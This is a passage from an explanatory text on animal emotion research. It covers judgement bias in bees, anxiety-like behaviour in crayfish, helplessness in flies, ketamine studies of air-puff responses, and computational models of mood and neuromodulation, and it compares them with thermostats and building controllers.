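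To generalize across contexts, a state triggered by one thing must also change the response to something else. Fan-in, where many triggers produce the same state, isn't enough. A burglar alarm has fan-in, since a broken window, a forced door or movement in the hall can each set it off, but it only rings a bell. Fan-out, where one state produces many responses, isn't enough either, because hiding, running and fighting can all be responses to the same tiger.

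### Judgement bias tests

Anxious or depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous information negatively. Researchers use judgement bias tests to look for the same tendency in animals. They teach an animal that one cue predicts a reward and another predicts a punishment or a smaller reward, then present cues that lie between the two and record which response it gives. Mendl (2026), in *Shared feelings?*, reports that researchers first developed the test for rats and have since used it in more than 200 studies of mammals, birds, fish, cephalopods and insects.

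The test relies on responses spreading to similar stimuli, since any animal will respond somewhat to a cue that resembles a rewarded one. It measures whether an earlier, unrelated event changes that response. Mendl suggests why evolution might have favoured such an effect. An animal that has just had bad experiences is probably in a place where more are likely, so it makes sense for it to expect less from an uncertain cue. In statistical terms, its state serves as a prior, its estimate of the odds before it examines the cue.

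### Shaken honeybees

Bateson, Desire and colleagues were the first to try this with an invertebrate, in *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* (2011). They harnessed honeybees and presented them with mixtures of two odours. A 1:9 mixture came with sugar solution, and a 9:1 mixture came with bitter quinine or, for some bees, much weaker sugar solution. A bee that expects sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it drinks through, so the researchers could see what each bee expected.

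After 12 training trials, the researchers shook half the bees on a laboratory mixer for 60 seconds to imitate a predator, such as a honey badger, breaking into the nest. Within five minutes, they began testing all the bees, without any reward, on the two familiar mixtures and three in between.

The comparison covered 78 shaken bees and 69 controls. Shaking did not significantly change how often bees responded overall (p = 0.19), but it changed how their responses depended on the odour (p = 0.005 for the interaction). Shaken bees responded as often as controls to the odour that signalled sugar, but less often to the learned negative odour and the mixture closest to it. In separate groups of bees, the researchers measured chemical signals in the haemolymph, the insect equivalent of blood. After shaking, average levels were lower by about half for dopamine, two-thirds for serotonin and a quarter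 for octopamine.

Shaking has no obvious connection with either odour, so this looks like generalization across contexts. But the largest effect was on responses to the negative odour, which wasn't meant to be ambiguous, and not on responses to the equal mixture. Bateson and colleagues point out that the task was difficult and that some bees still responded to the negative odour as if sugar would follow, so shaking could make them more cautious.

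Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, raise another possibility, that shaking made the bees better at telling odours apart. Their mathematical model helps to separate the two explanations. Let *C* be a cue's position on a scale from good to bad, *B* the boundary at which the bee changes its answer, and *σ* the noise in its perception. The probability that the bee treats the cue as good is

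P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*B* − *C*)/*σ*))

A more pessimistic bee has a lower *B*, which shifts the whole curve towards the good end of the scale. A bee that discriminates better has a smaller *σ*, which makes the curve steeper. Bateson and colleagues found a steeper curve, which supports better discrimination as the explanation. But better discrimination should normally also have increased responses to the good odour, and those responses didn't increase. Neither explanation fully fits the results, although shaking clearly affected the bees' performance on an unrelated task.

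### Bumblebees that had to choose

Another weakness of the honeybee test is that a bee gives the pessimistic answer by doing nothing, which it would also do if it were tired, distracted or not hungry. Procenko and colleagues therefore designed a test in which a bee had to act to give the pessimistic answer.

Researchers trained bumblebees to fly into an arena with a coloured screen and two tubes. When the screen was blue, for example, the left tube held a 50 per cent sugar solution and the right tube held water. When it was green, the right tube held a 30 per cent sugar solution and the left tube held water. The colours and sides varied from bee to bee. Before each of five test flights, they shook 16 bees for 60 seconds and trapped another 16 under a sponge on a robotic arm for three seconds. A further 16 flew in undisturbed. Both tubes held water during the tests.

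Every bee made a choice every time, and the bees chose correctly at the two familiar colours. At the intermediate colours, stressed bees were more likely than control bees to enter the tube associated with weaker sugar. On a scale from 1 (the high-reward colour) to 5 (the low-reward colour), the fitted boundary *B* was 3.38 for control bees, 2.55 for shaken bees and 2.68 for trapped bees. With the fitted *σ* of 0.56, the formula gives a typical control bee about a 66 per cent chance of choosing the high-reward tube at the middle colour (*C* = 3), compared with 31 per cent for a shaken bee and 36 per cent for a trapped one. The researchers found no difference in steepness, so this time the curve moved sideways, as pessimism predicts.

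This is much better evidence than the honeybee result. A loss of motivation or attention should have made bees fail to choose or make mistakes with the familiar colours. In a separate check on 36 bees, neither kind of stress changed how fast they drank.

Stress might still have made the stronger sugar less attractive. But even if stressed bees had valued both solutions equally, their boundary should have been at the midpoint, 3, and it was lower. In the model, the rest of the shift has to come from a lower expectation of the high reward. If shaken bees valued the two solutions as control bees did, they behaved as if the high reward had a 6 per cent chance of being available, which is oddly low given that it had been available half the time in training. Procenko and colleagues also find this surprising, and suggest that the bees may have seen the intermediate colours less clearly than the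 model assumes.

The researchers registered their hypothesis and analysis in advance, but the experimenter knew which treatment each bee had received. They had predicted that pessimistic bees would choose more slowly, but the trapped bees chose faster than controls. If speed had been taken as a sign of optimism, the trapped bees would have been classified as optimistic.

### Injured bees and bees given sugar

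Harm doesn't always make bees more cautious. In *Age and attitude*, a study of 389 honeybees, Kuszewska, Żmuda and Gajda (2025) anaesthetized some bees with carbon dioxide for half an hour and pricked others in the thorax with a needle. Both treatments shortened the bees' lives. The next day the researchers trained and tested the bees much as Bateson and colleagues had. The treated bees responded more than untreated bees to all three intermediate odours, and no differently to the two familiar ones. Bees infected with the gut parasite *Nosema* also responded more. "Rebel" workers, which develop without a queen in the colony and live longer than ordinary workers, responded less.

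Kuszewska and colleagues think life expectancy explains this, since workers with less time left tend to take on riskier tasks for the colony. They also note that earlier researchers shook bees after training and tested them almost immediately, whereas the injured bees had a day to recover before training. They concede that the responses may reflect motivation more than emotion. An injured bee that needed more sugar would also extend its proboscis more often, and this test, unlike Procenko's, can't be used to separate the two explanations. Either way, an effect carried over, but its direction didn't match whether the event was good or bad for the bee, which makes it harder to infer the valence of a bee's state from its judgements.

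Researchers have had a similar dispute about pleasant experiences. Baciadonna and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Solvi and colleagues gave bumblebees an unexpected drop of strong sugar solution before a test with ambiguous colours. These bees flew to the ambiguous colours sooner than bees that had received nothing. They also recovered faster from a simulated predator attack, and a drug that blocks dopamine receptors abolished both effects. The faster recovery is the better evidence of generalization, because sugar has much less to do with an attack than with searching flowers for more sugar.

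Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017), in *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, suggest a simpler explanation for the optimism, that a taste of sugar increases a bee's motivation to feed. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025) answers that motivation is itself a mental state, so this only replaces one emotion-related explanation with another. That answer is weak because hunger is also a motivational state, and Adolphs explicitly doesn't count it as an emotion.

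A 2025 study by Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues, which Mendl discusses, deals better with the objection that sugar just gives bees more energy. Bees in a maze had to turn one way for strong sugar and the other way for weak sugar, depending on the colour they saw. When the colour was ambiguous, bees that had just received sugar were more likely than controls to turn the way that led to strong sugar. Extra energy might make a bee fly faster, but it wouldn't tell it which way to turn. The same researchers found that bees also became quicker to visit ambiguous flowers after spending 30 seconds with a sugar-fed bee, though not if the two had met in the dark. Eating sugar and meeting a sugar-fed bee therefore apparently produce the same state.

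Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, doubt that optimism is needed to explain such results. They used six colours, A to F, and taught bumblebees that C held sugar and F held water. Animals trained this way often show peak shift, in which avoiding F pushes their preference past C towards B. Bees that then received a surprise drop of sugar visited D, which lies between C and F, more often than control bees did, as optimism would predict. But they also tended to visit B less, even though B was just as untried as D.

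Strang and Muth concluded that the sugar had reduced the peak shift. To check, they trained other bees with the rewarded colour alone, or with two colours closer together, so that control bees would show little or no peak shift. The difference between sugar-fed bees and controls disappeared. If they are right, the drop of sugar still altered later choices among flowers, but by changing how far a learned avoidance spreads, so the altered choices are poor evidence of a good mood.

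### Crayfish after shocks and defeats

Crayfish need no training for this kind of test because they already prefer dark places, though they also explore lit ones. Researchers put a crayfish in an underwater maze shaped like a plus sign, with two lit arms and two dark ones, and measure how long it spends in the light. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (2025) describes how Fossat and colleagues gave crayfish repeated electric shocks before putting them in such a maze. Shocked animals preferred the dark arms much more strongly than unshocked ones did, and more shocks produced a stronger preference. The effect had almost disappeared an hour later.

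Bacqué-Cazenave, Cattaert and colleagues (2017), in *Social harassment induces anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish*, used other crayfish instead of shocks. They put pairs of similar-sized males in a small tank for 20 minutes. One male gave up after about six minutes on average, but it couldn't leave, and the winner often kept attacking it. In the maze afterwards, losers spent 17.7 per cent of their time in the lit arms, compared with 30.4 per cent for winners and 31.6 per cent for crayfish that had met no opponent. Losers avoided the light more if the winner had approached and attacked them more often after the fight, but the number of attacks during the fight made no detectable difference.

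Being attacked has no obvious connection with the arms of a maze. One possible link is that a lamp lit the fighting tank from above, so losers may have learned to associate bright light with attacks. Such learning would usually last longer than the hour or so it took the effect of shocks to wear off, but the harassment experiment doesn't rule out this kind of learning.

Serotonin seems to be part of the mechanism. The losers' brains contained an average of 691 picograms of serotonin per milligram, compared with 486 in winners and 236 in isolated crayfish. Before the encounter, some of the likely losers received an injection of methysergide, which blocks several kinds of serotonin receptor. These animals still lost and retreated, but they did not become wary of the light afterwards, spending 35 per cent of their time in the lit arms.

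Raised serotonin isn't a reliable sign of anxiety. Bacqué-Cazenave, Bharatiya and colleagues conclude in *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior* (2020) that serotonin fine-tunes most behaviours, including movement, sleep and feeding, rather than switching a particular one on or off. Serotonin fell in the haemolymph of shaken bees but rose in the brains of harassed crayfish. Its effects on avoidance also vary. In *Acute fluoxetine exposure alters crab anxiety-like behaviour, but not aggressiveness* (2016), shore crabs lost their preference for the dark after exposure to fluoxetine (Prozac), which prolongs serotonin's action, whereas crayfish injected with serotonin avoid the light.

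### What the anxiety drug adds

Bacqué-Cazenave, Cattaert and colleagues also gave losers chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug, between the 20 minutes in the tank and the maze. The seven treated losers spent 53.8 per cent of their time in the lit arms, compared with 19.8 per cent for losers injected with salt water.

Because the drug came after the harassment, treated and untreated losers had been through the same experience. If losers avoided the light only because they were injured or exhausted, the drug shouldn't have made them enter it. This is good evidence that a changeable internal state connected the harassment to the avoidance, and that this state shares some chemistry with human anxiety.

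The researchers go further and say that the drug's effect confirms that the crayfish's state is homologous to human anxiety, meaning that both derive from a state in a common ancestor. One drug can't establish that, because benzodiazepines such as chlordiazepoxide act on receptors for GABA, a chemical that reduces the activity of neurons throughout the nervous system. *Metabolomics Reveal Key Metabolic Pathway Responses to Anxiety State Regulated by Serotonin* (2024) describes a related drug, clonazepam, which regulates these receptors and opens channels for chloride ions. Doctors also use benzodiazepines to stop epileptic seizures, which aren't a kind of anxiety, so a response to the drug doesn't show that a state is anxiety.

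The treated losers spent 53.8 per cent of their time in the light, much more than the 31.6 per cent typical of undisturbed crayfish. Half the arms were lit, so an animal with no preference would spend about that much time in the light. The drug may have removed the crayfish's ordinary preference for the dark as well as the effect of harassment. But the team had previously found that the drug has no effect on unstressed crayfish, and with only seven treated animals, some of the excess may be chance.

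### Flies whose helplessness stayed put

After shocks that it can't control, an animal may stop trying to escape even when escape becomes possible. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. They first described it in dogs, which became passive even in surroundings very different from where they had been shocked. Batsching, Wolf and Heisenberg (2016), in *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, looked for the effect in fruit flies and found that it carried over to different surroundings much less than it did in dogs.

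The experiment used pairs of flies, each in its own small dark chamber. Whenever the "master" fly stood still for more than a second, both flies received a shock, which stopped when the master started walking. The "yoked" fly received the same shocks at the same times but had no control over them. Comparing the two flies separates the effect of having no control from the effect of the shocks themselves.

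After 20 minutes, the yoked flies walked less and more slowly than the masters, and this continued for at least ten minutes without shocks. The yoked flies also took twice as long as the masters to leave the chamber for a lit tube, and at first they failed to learn to avoid the end of the chamber where they received shocks. Helplessness thus affected several behaviours, but only in or around the original chamber. The difference between masters and yoked flies disappeared when the researchers moved them to a box of similar size without electric grids or humid air. It was also absent when males courted females and when flies walked around an open arena. Handling did not explain this, because the difference remained in flies that were taken out and put back in a shock chamber.

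In the open arena, however, masters and yoked flies both walked less than flies that had received no shocks. The effect of being shocked carried over to new surroundings, but the effect of lacking control did not. An animal can therefore meet the criterion for one state and fail it for another, even when both states come from the same 20 minutes.

The negative results aren't conclusive, because Batsching and colleagues used only 20 to 29 pairs in each new setting, compared with 220 in the main experiment, and may have missed a small effect. Longer stress may also affect behaviour in more settings. Batsching and colleagues mention flies that were slow to court after uncontrollable shaking for eight hours a day over three days. *Drosophila melanogaster as a neurobehavioral model for sex differences in stress response* (2025) describes male flies that, after prolonged vibration without food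 or water, failed to climb and didn't feed on something sweet even when hungry. Those flies may have been too weak to climb, but Baciadonna and colleagues note that flies stressed by prolonged vibration still move towards light normally.

### A building with a smoke alarm

Suppose a smoke detector goes off in the basement of an office block. The building's controller sends the lifts to the ground floor and stops responding to call buttons upstairs. It unlocks the doors that normally require a card and shuts down the ventilation, which could spread the smoke. It stays in this mode until somebody resets it.

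The building seems to meet the definition. A call button on the ninth floor has nothing in common with smoke in the basement, but the controller responds differently to the same press after the alarm. During the alarm, a stuffy meeting room also doesn't get the extra fresh air it normally would. If these changes were counted as parts of a single response to fire, a fly's reluctance to return to its food after a shadow has passed could also be counted as part of its response to the shadow, and neither example would be generalization.

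A better objection is that an engineer had to specify each of these effects. A lift installed next year won't respond to the alarm until somebody connects it. Neither a designer nor evolution had connected shaking to the colours in Procenko's arena. The bees had only just learned what those colours meant, and shaking still changed how they responded to intermediate colours. This suggests a stricter criterion, that the state must also affect newly learned responses without anyone adding a connection for each.

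The building doesn't meet the stricter criterion, and neither does much of the evidence from animals. Crayfish prefer the dark and flies eat when hungry without having to learn to. Of the experiments described here, those on bees come closest to meeting the criterion.

An engineer could also meet this criterion with a controller that learns from experience. Suppose the controller chooses between risky and safe actions and multiplies the expected payoff of every risky action by a number, *k*, which is normally 1. A risky action with a 60 per cent chance of earning 10 points is then worth 6, so the controller chooses it over a safe action worth 4. If an alarm lowers *k* to 0.5, the risky action is worth only 3, and the controller chooses the safe one. *k* affects every choice, including those the controller learned to make yesterday. This controller would show a judgement bias, and although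 it is far more complicated than a thermostat, a single number produces the bias.

### How unrelated two contexts must be

A passenger would consider smoke and lift calls unrelated, but a fire engineer would consider them closely related, because smoke can spread through lift shafts and people can get trapped in lifts. It is similarly unclear whether the contexts in the animal experiments are unrelated. A rival's attacks and a brightly lit corridor look and feel quite different, but both may mean danger to a crayfish. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* (2021) reports that anxiety-like caution improves survival in amphipods, small relatives of shrimps, when a predator is present.

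If carrying over is useful, the two contexts can't be completely unrelated. Procenko and colleagues suggest that bees lower their expectations after an attack because an attack is a sign of a dangerous environment, where caution is useful. If being shaken had no bearing on a bee's prospects, lower expectations would be a mistake, and natural selection should tend to remove them. A criterion that required completely unrelated contexts would therefore count only mistakes, such as the driver's outburst at the shopkeeper. It makes more sense to require that the two stimuli don't resemble each other and have never occurred together, but to allow that both may matter to the animal for similar reasons.

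How similar two contexts are also depends on who is judging. Batsching's shock chamber and heat box are small boxes that look nearly identical to a person, but the flies behaved as if they were different places. An experimenter who judged by eye might have treated them as one context and concluded that helplessness fades quickly, when it lasts but doesn't transfer. Researchers could reduce this problem by training the animal to respond to one stimulus or place and testing whether the response spreads to the other. If it doesn't, the animal treats the two as separate. The bee and crayfish researchers didn't run such a check, and reasonably assumed that shaking isn't like an odour and a rival isn't like a corridor.

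Researchers also disagree about what carry-over shows when they find it. Adolphs cites agitated bees as an example of how emotion affects decisions in animals, but adds that many such effects come from moods or other states that aren't strictly emotions. He also thinks the line between emotions and simpler states may turn out to be more a matter of convention than of discovery. An ordinary thermostat fails the criterion wherever that line is drawn, because it responds to only one kind of stimulus. The building controller passes or fails depending on whether the criterion includes newly learned responses, which researchers have not agreed on.

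## Changing attention, learning and decision across the whole system

The learning controller became cautious after an alarm by changing one number, *k*, which affected every choice it made. This is a simple case of global modulation, in which a single state changes the way many processes run. Modulation changes the rule that turns inputs into outputs, whereas an ordinary controller responds to an event by producing an output. The effects of modulation therefore depend on what else the system is doing at the time.

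The proportional heater from earlier supplied 500 watts per degree of error, a constant that engineers call the gain. If the room goes from one degree too cold to two, the heater's output doubles but its gain stays the same. If something cuts the gain to 250 watts per degree, the heater supplies half as much heat for every error. This change in gain is modulation, but it isn't global, because the heater has only one process to modulate.

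*What is “learning rate”, and why should we expect a learning-rate-modulation mechanism* draws a similar distinction for brains, between reward prediction error and learning rate. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. It is an input to learning and can be positive or negative. The learning rate is a setting that determines how far the animal revises its expectation for a given error, and it can't sensibly be negative. Either a big error or a high learning rate can produce a lot of learning, so an experimenter who measures only how much an animal has learned can't tell which of them changed.

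Fear seems to change many processes at once. Someone facing a man with a knife tends to watch the knife and may be unable to describe the man's face afterwards. They decide quickly, weighing few alternatives, and may remember the knife for years. Anderson and Adolphs cite work on how fear also alters the senses. A frightened face has wide eyes and nostrils, which take in more information, while a disgusted face narrows both. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people recall an event better if their amygdala was more active when they experienced it. Goldenberg and Gross have this kind of reorganization in mind when they object to definitions of emotion that might include thermostats.

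### Puffs of air in people and mice

If one state changes processing throughout the brain, researchers should be able to detect it there. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience in humans*, Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025) looked for such a state using a puff of air to the eye, like the one opticians use to measure eye pressure. The puff is unpleasant but harmless, it works on both mice and people, and experimenters can time it precisely.

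They began with four healthy volunteers aged 22 to 51. Each volunteer came in twice, 10 to 14 days apart, and received a 40-minute infusion of ketamine (0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight) on one visit and salt water on the other. Neither the volunteers nor the staff looking after them knew which infusion was which. Ketamine is an anaesthetic, but at this dose people stay awake, feel detached from what is happening and have blunted emotions. About half an hour into each infusion, a machine delivered 40 puffs of about 60 milliseconds each, in blocks of eight.

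When given salt water, the volunteers blinked almost at once and then kept the eye partly closed. The researchers measured the blink between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after the puff, and the later closure between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds. Ketamine preserved the blink but reduced the later closure. The volunteers still noticed the puffs but largely stopped describing them as unpleasant. Kauvar and colleagues therefore treat the blink as a reflex and the later closure as part of an emotional response.

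Half a second of squinting is weak evidence of an emotion, but the researchers found more when they gave the mice eight puffs, three seconds apart. The late closure grew from puff to puff and faded slowly after the last one. In a separate test, six mice could lick a spout for a sweet drink, and a series of puffs made them lick less for some time afterwards, which protecting the eye doesn't explain.

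In five mice, ketamine at 50 milligrams per kilogram preserved the blink but greatly reduced the late closure, which no longer built up or lingered. Phencyclidine (PCP), a related drug, did the same at 20 milligrams per kilogram. Full anaesthesia, produced by adding a sedative to ketamine, abolished both responses. Diazepam did not affect the two responses differently, as ketamine had, although it belongs to the same family as the anti-anxiety drug that led harassed crayfish to enter the light again. The puffs may therefore have caused a state closer to discomfort than to anxiety.

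### A broadcast without the emotional response

The researchers recorded from inside the brains of epilepsy patients whose surgeons had already implanted electrodes to investigate their seizures. Sixteen patients received the puffs before, during and after ketamine. The researchers set aside two who had received the drug as a rapid injection. Of the other 14, they analysed the seven whose late eye closure fell significantly on ketamine and then recovered. Most patients in the study received the same dose as the volunteers.

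This selection makes sense for studying what changes in the brain when the late closure decreases. It can't show how reliably ketamine reduces the closure, because half the eligible patients lacked the required pattern. Some of them had hardly squinted in the first place, and others were taking lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug that weakens ketamine's effects.

Recordings from 458 sites in the seven patients showed the puff's signal spreading rapidly across the brain, followed by slower activity. The pattern didn't appear when patients blinked spontaneously, or when the machine made its usual noise but pointed away from the face, so eyelid movement and surprise at the noise can't explain it. During the infusion, the slower activity shrank while the overall fast response remained. The slower activity recovered afterwards.

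The researchers also recorded thousands of neurons in ten mice given a higher dose of ketamine, 100 milligrams per kilogram. Activity still rose quickly in most regions after a puff, but it faded sooner. Without the drug, slow activity built up over eight puffs, levelled off, and took tens of seconds to fade. Under ketamine, each puff still caused a brief rise, but activity didn't build up from one puff to the next.

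Kauvar and colleagues reproduced this with a leaky integrator that has a maximum level. One time constant sets how fast the state rises during a puff, and another, τ, sets how fast it decays afterwards. Changing τ alone let the model fit the recordings both with and without ketamine, but changing only the strength of the input or the speed of the rise did not. The gap between puffs was 2.75 seconds, so if τ fell from 20 seconds to one (values chosen only for illustration), the share of the state remaining at the next puff would fall from 87 per cent to 6 per cent.

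The emotional response fell while the broadcast remained, so broadcast alone was not enough to produce it. This matters for the definition of global modulation, because a signal can reach every part of a system without modulating it. A thermostat, for example, could send its temperature reading to every appliance in the house without changing how any of them worked.

In the patients, ketamine also weakened part of the broadcast, namely some of the fast activity in networks involved in emotion and attention, and this may have mattered. Among other effects, the drug changes the brain's rhythms and reduces coordination between regions. In mice, it even shortened the activity that followed a neutral tone. That activity was already briefer than the response to a puff, but it shows that lasting, widespread activity is not unique to emotion.

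The study also measured where the state occurred much more thoroughly than it measured the state's effects. Kauvar and colleagues suggest that the state acts as a "global context" for local circuits, another term for global modulation. But they didn't test whether the puffs narrowed attention, sped up decisions or strengthened memory. They did find that the mice licked less, which shows an effect on one other behaviour.

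### Chemicals as settings

A brain could change many processes at once by releasing chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. Small groups of cells make them and send fibres to much of the brain. ATR, a Japanese research institute, described these systems as a possible mechanism for "metalearning", in which a brain adjusts the settings of its own learning.

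The neuroscientist Kenji Doya worked this out in a 2002 proposal, which OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning* explains. It draws on reinforcement learning, in which a learner estimates how much reward each action will bring and revises the estimates by trial and error. In Doya's proposal, dopamine carries the prediction error, and the other three chemicals control settings:

- Acetylcholine sets the learning rate, α. With α = 0.1, an estimate averages over roughly the last ten experiences. With α = 0.5 it averages over about two.
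- Noradrenaline sets the randomness of choice, through a number β. The probability of choosing an action worth *Q* is proportional to e^(β*Q*). If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the learner picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 95 per cent of the time when β is 3.
- Serotonin sets the time horizon, γ. The learner multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step it has to wait. A reward of 10 that is five steps away is worth 5.9 now if γ is 0.9, but only 0.3 if γ is 0.5.

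Fear might use these settings. An animal that has just escaped a predator would benefit from learning a lot from that one experience (higher α), sticking to the best escape route it knows (higher β), and ignoring next week's food (lower γ). These changes would also alter choices that have nothing to do with predators.

The speed of decisions can also be a setting. In a common model, evidence for two options accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one of them, and a lower threshold gives faster decisions but more mistakes. Trimmer, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*, used a model of this type for an animal deciding whether to approach something that might help or harm it. They found that two adjustable dispositions, which they call expectation and preparedness, are enough for the animal to decide optimally, so global modulation may need very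 few settings.

The idea that each chemical controls one setting now looks too simple. OIST describes experiments in which activating serotonin neurons made animals more willing to wait for a reward, as Doya's proposal predicts. But other experiments link the same neurons to switching between choices, and a 2021 model links them to the learning rate, which Doya had assigned to acetylcholine. Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002) proposed instead that steady serotonin activity signals the long-run average reward. If so, this activity would be information the learner uses rather than a setting.

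The broader idea that drugs can change settings has better support. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, 102 people learned which choices were rewarded, both in stable periods and in periods when the odds kept changing. Methylphenidate, which increases the action of dopamine and noradrenaline, made them adjust their learning rate more to suit the conditions. But this effect doesn't require an emotion. Doya's proposal explains how a brain could modulate itself globally, and the same mechanism could operate when it is hungry or tired.

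### Mood as a running average of surprises

*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) gives a precise account of how mood might change learning. If an animal that feeds from many fruit trees learns about each tree separately, it will be slow to notice that a sunny spring has improved all of them. The paper proposes that mood helps by making the animal treat several good surprises in a row as a sign that things are improving generally, and so raise its expectations faster.

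Let *r* be the fruit the animal finds at a tree, *v* the amount it expected there, and *m* its mood. The surprise is *r* − *v*. After each visit, the animal updates both its expectation and its mood:

new *v* = *v* + η × (*r* − *v* + *m*)

new *m* = *m* + η × ((*r* − *v*) − *m*)

Here η is the learning rate, and mood has its full effect on reward, although the original model lets the strength of that effect vary. In the first equation, mood is added to each reward, making it seem larger or smaller than it is. The second equation makes mood a running average of recent surprises, which is a leaky integrator.

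Suppose the animal expects 10 fruits from every tree, but sunshine has raised each tree's yield to 14, and η is 0.25. The animal starts in a neutral mood and visits four trees in turn.

| Tree | Mood on arrival | New expectation with mood | New expectation without mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 11.25 | 11.00 |
| C | 1.75 | 11.44 | 11.00 |
| D | 2.31 | 11.58 | 11.00 |

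Every tree surprises the animal by the same amount, but the animal learns more from each one as its mood improves. If the next tree stands in the shade and still has only 10 fruits, the animal's mood, now 2.73, leads it to wrongly raise its expectation for that tree to 10.68.

Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2022), in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage*, also treat mood as a leaky running total, but they add up how much better the animal's actions turned out than what it would typically get in the same situation, rather than surprises. Mood can then depend on what the animal did and could have done, as well as on what it received. In their model, too, mood speeds up learning by pushing behaviour further in a direction that has been working.

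People's reports fit the claim that mood follows surprises. Eldar and colleagues describe a gambling game that 18,420 people played on their phones. Players' happiness depended on whether they were doing better than expected, not on how much they had won in total. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) tested a model of this kind on several groups. The model accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in happiness ratings in laboratory and online groups, and just under half in a clinical group.

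The claim that mood then changes learning has weaker support. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, asked 56 people to choose between slot machines that paid out 25 cents at different rates. Each player then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune and moved on to new machines. At the end, the players chose between machines with similar odds from before and after the wheel spin.

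Players whose answers to a questionnaire suggested unstable moods preferred the later machines if they had won the $7, and the earlier ones if they had lost it. Players with stable moods showed no such bias. In the first group, a reward-sensitive part of the brain also responded more strongly to payouts after a win and more weakly after a loss. Its response to the appearance of the machines didn't change in this way, so Eldar and Niv concluded that mood had altered the value of rewards without a general change in arousal or attention. Mood therefore modulated how players responded to rewards, but this effect is surprisingly narrow given that modulation by emotion is supposed to be global.

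When mood changes how large rewards seem, it can also cause further changes in mood. *Navigating Uncertainty* describes Eldar and Niv's model, in which the learner multiplies each reward by *f*^*m*, where *m* is mood on a scale from −1 to 1. If *f* is 1.2, a reward of 10 counts as 12 in the best possible mood and 8.3 in the worst. In a simulation where every reward was 10, a good mood inflated the learner's expectations, disappointment followed, and mood and expectations kept swinging up and down. Both settled when *f* was set to 1, which removes mood's effect on rewards.

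### Hot processors, hunger and caffeine

When a laptop's processor overheats, it lowers its clock speed, and every program runs more slowly. The heat threatens the machine, varies in degree, and lasts until the processor cools. If global modulation means only that one state changes many processes, an overheating processor meets that criterion more fully than a frightened mouse does.

One reply is that an overheating processor slows every process alike, while fear prioritises some processes over others. On a hot laptop, a spreadsheet produces the same total later, while a chess program with ten seconds per move examines fewer positions and may choose a worse move. But the heat doesn't prioritise defensive moves over attacking ones, or chess over spreadsheets. A stricter criterion could require the state to shift priorities among processes in a way that suits the event that caused it.

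The stricter criterion excludes the overheating processor but not a phone in low-power mode. The phone dims its screen, stops fetching email and pauses background apps, but still takes calls, which are sensible priorities when its battery is nearly empty. A critic could object that an engineer chose each of these changes separately, as with the smoke alarm and the lifts. That objection is harder to make about the robots that Li and colleagues describe, which have battery sensors and cut back some activities and move more carefully as their power runs down. By this account, nobody programmed the robots to be anxious, and they became cautious because a flat battery would stop them completing their tasks.

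Controllers that adjust their own gain raise a different problem. Engineers build controllers that monitor their own performance and respond more strongly when errors keep growing. *How mood tunes prediction* gives a similar account of mood, in which mood reflects whether a system's errors are growing or shrinking. A thermostat could keep a running average of changes in its error and use it to set its gain. That average would be a state that altered how the thermostat responded and tracked whether things were getting better or worse.

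This thermostat's change is not "global", because it affects only one process. Connecting the same running average to 200 room heaters shouldn't make a difference, since they would be 200 copies of one process. The criterion therefore has to count kinds of process, such as perceiving, remembering and choosing. It also has to define what counts as a process, because the gain is a setting of the heater but also the output of whatever mechanism adjusts it.

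Hunger, sleep and caffeine all change several kinds of brain processes. Anderson and Adolphs report that hunger makes flies more sensitive to sugar, because dopamine boosts the signals from their taste neurons. Kauvar and colleagues mention earlier recordings in which hunger and thirst shaped activity across the brains of laboratory animals. Sleep changes perception, memory and movement more than most emotions do. Coffee makes a tired person more alert in almost any task.

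Global modulation can't be sufficient for an emotion, because caffeine, sleep and hunger also change attention, learning and decisions across the whole system. These states are usually excluded because of what causes them. Caffeine acts on the brain without the drinker having to register that anything significant has happened, and sleep depends largely on the time of day and how long an animal has been awake. Adolphs excludes hunger because it isn't about something in the environment. These are reasonable grounds for excluding them, but none concerns modulation, so a definition that includes global modulation still needs a separate requirement about causes.

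### Mild and brief emotions

The criterion may also exclude too much. Someone who smiles at a pun or is briefly irritated by a slow cashier seems to have an emotion, but neither reaction probably changes how the person learns or remembers for the rest of the afternoon. If an emotion must have system-wide effects, these reactions aren't emotions.

Stronger feelings can also leave learning unchanged. In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, winning on a wheel of fortune made people happier and losing made them less happy, and the change in mood lasted through the learning task that followed. But in two studies it had no significant effect on how often they chose the better-paying shapes. *What is in the feedback?* reports that people in an induced sad mood did no worse at learning uncertain rewards than people in a happy or neutral mood.

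Any effects may be limited to particular tasks. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* examined whether mood explained day-to-day changes in how people learned. In a task with several options, people seemed to learn more from losses when stressed and less when happy. In a task where the better option switched from time to time, neither stress nor happiness made a detectable difference.

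These experiments may have tested the wrong thing or tested at the wrong time. The wheel-of-fortune studies found differences in which shapes people preferred 24 and 48 hours later, which a same-day test would have missed. *What is in the feedback?* suggests that arousal may matter more than whether a mood is good or bad, and sadness is a low-arousal state. Brain chemistry may matter too. In *A mechanistic account of serotonin’s impact on mood*, positive mood affected learning in people taking a common type of antidepressant that prolongs serotonin's action.

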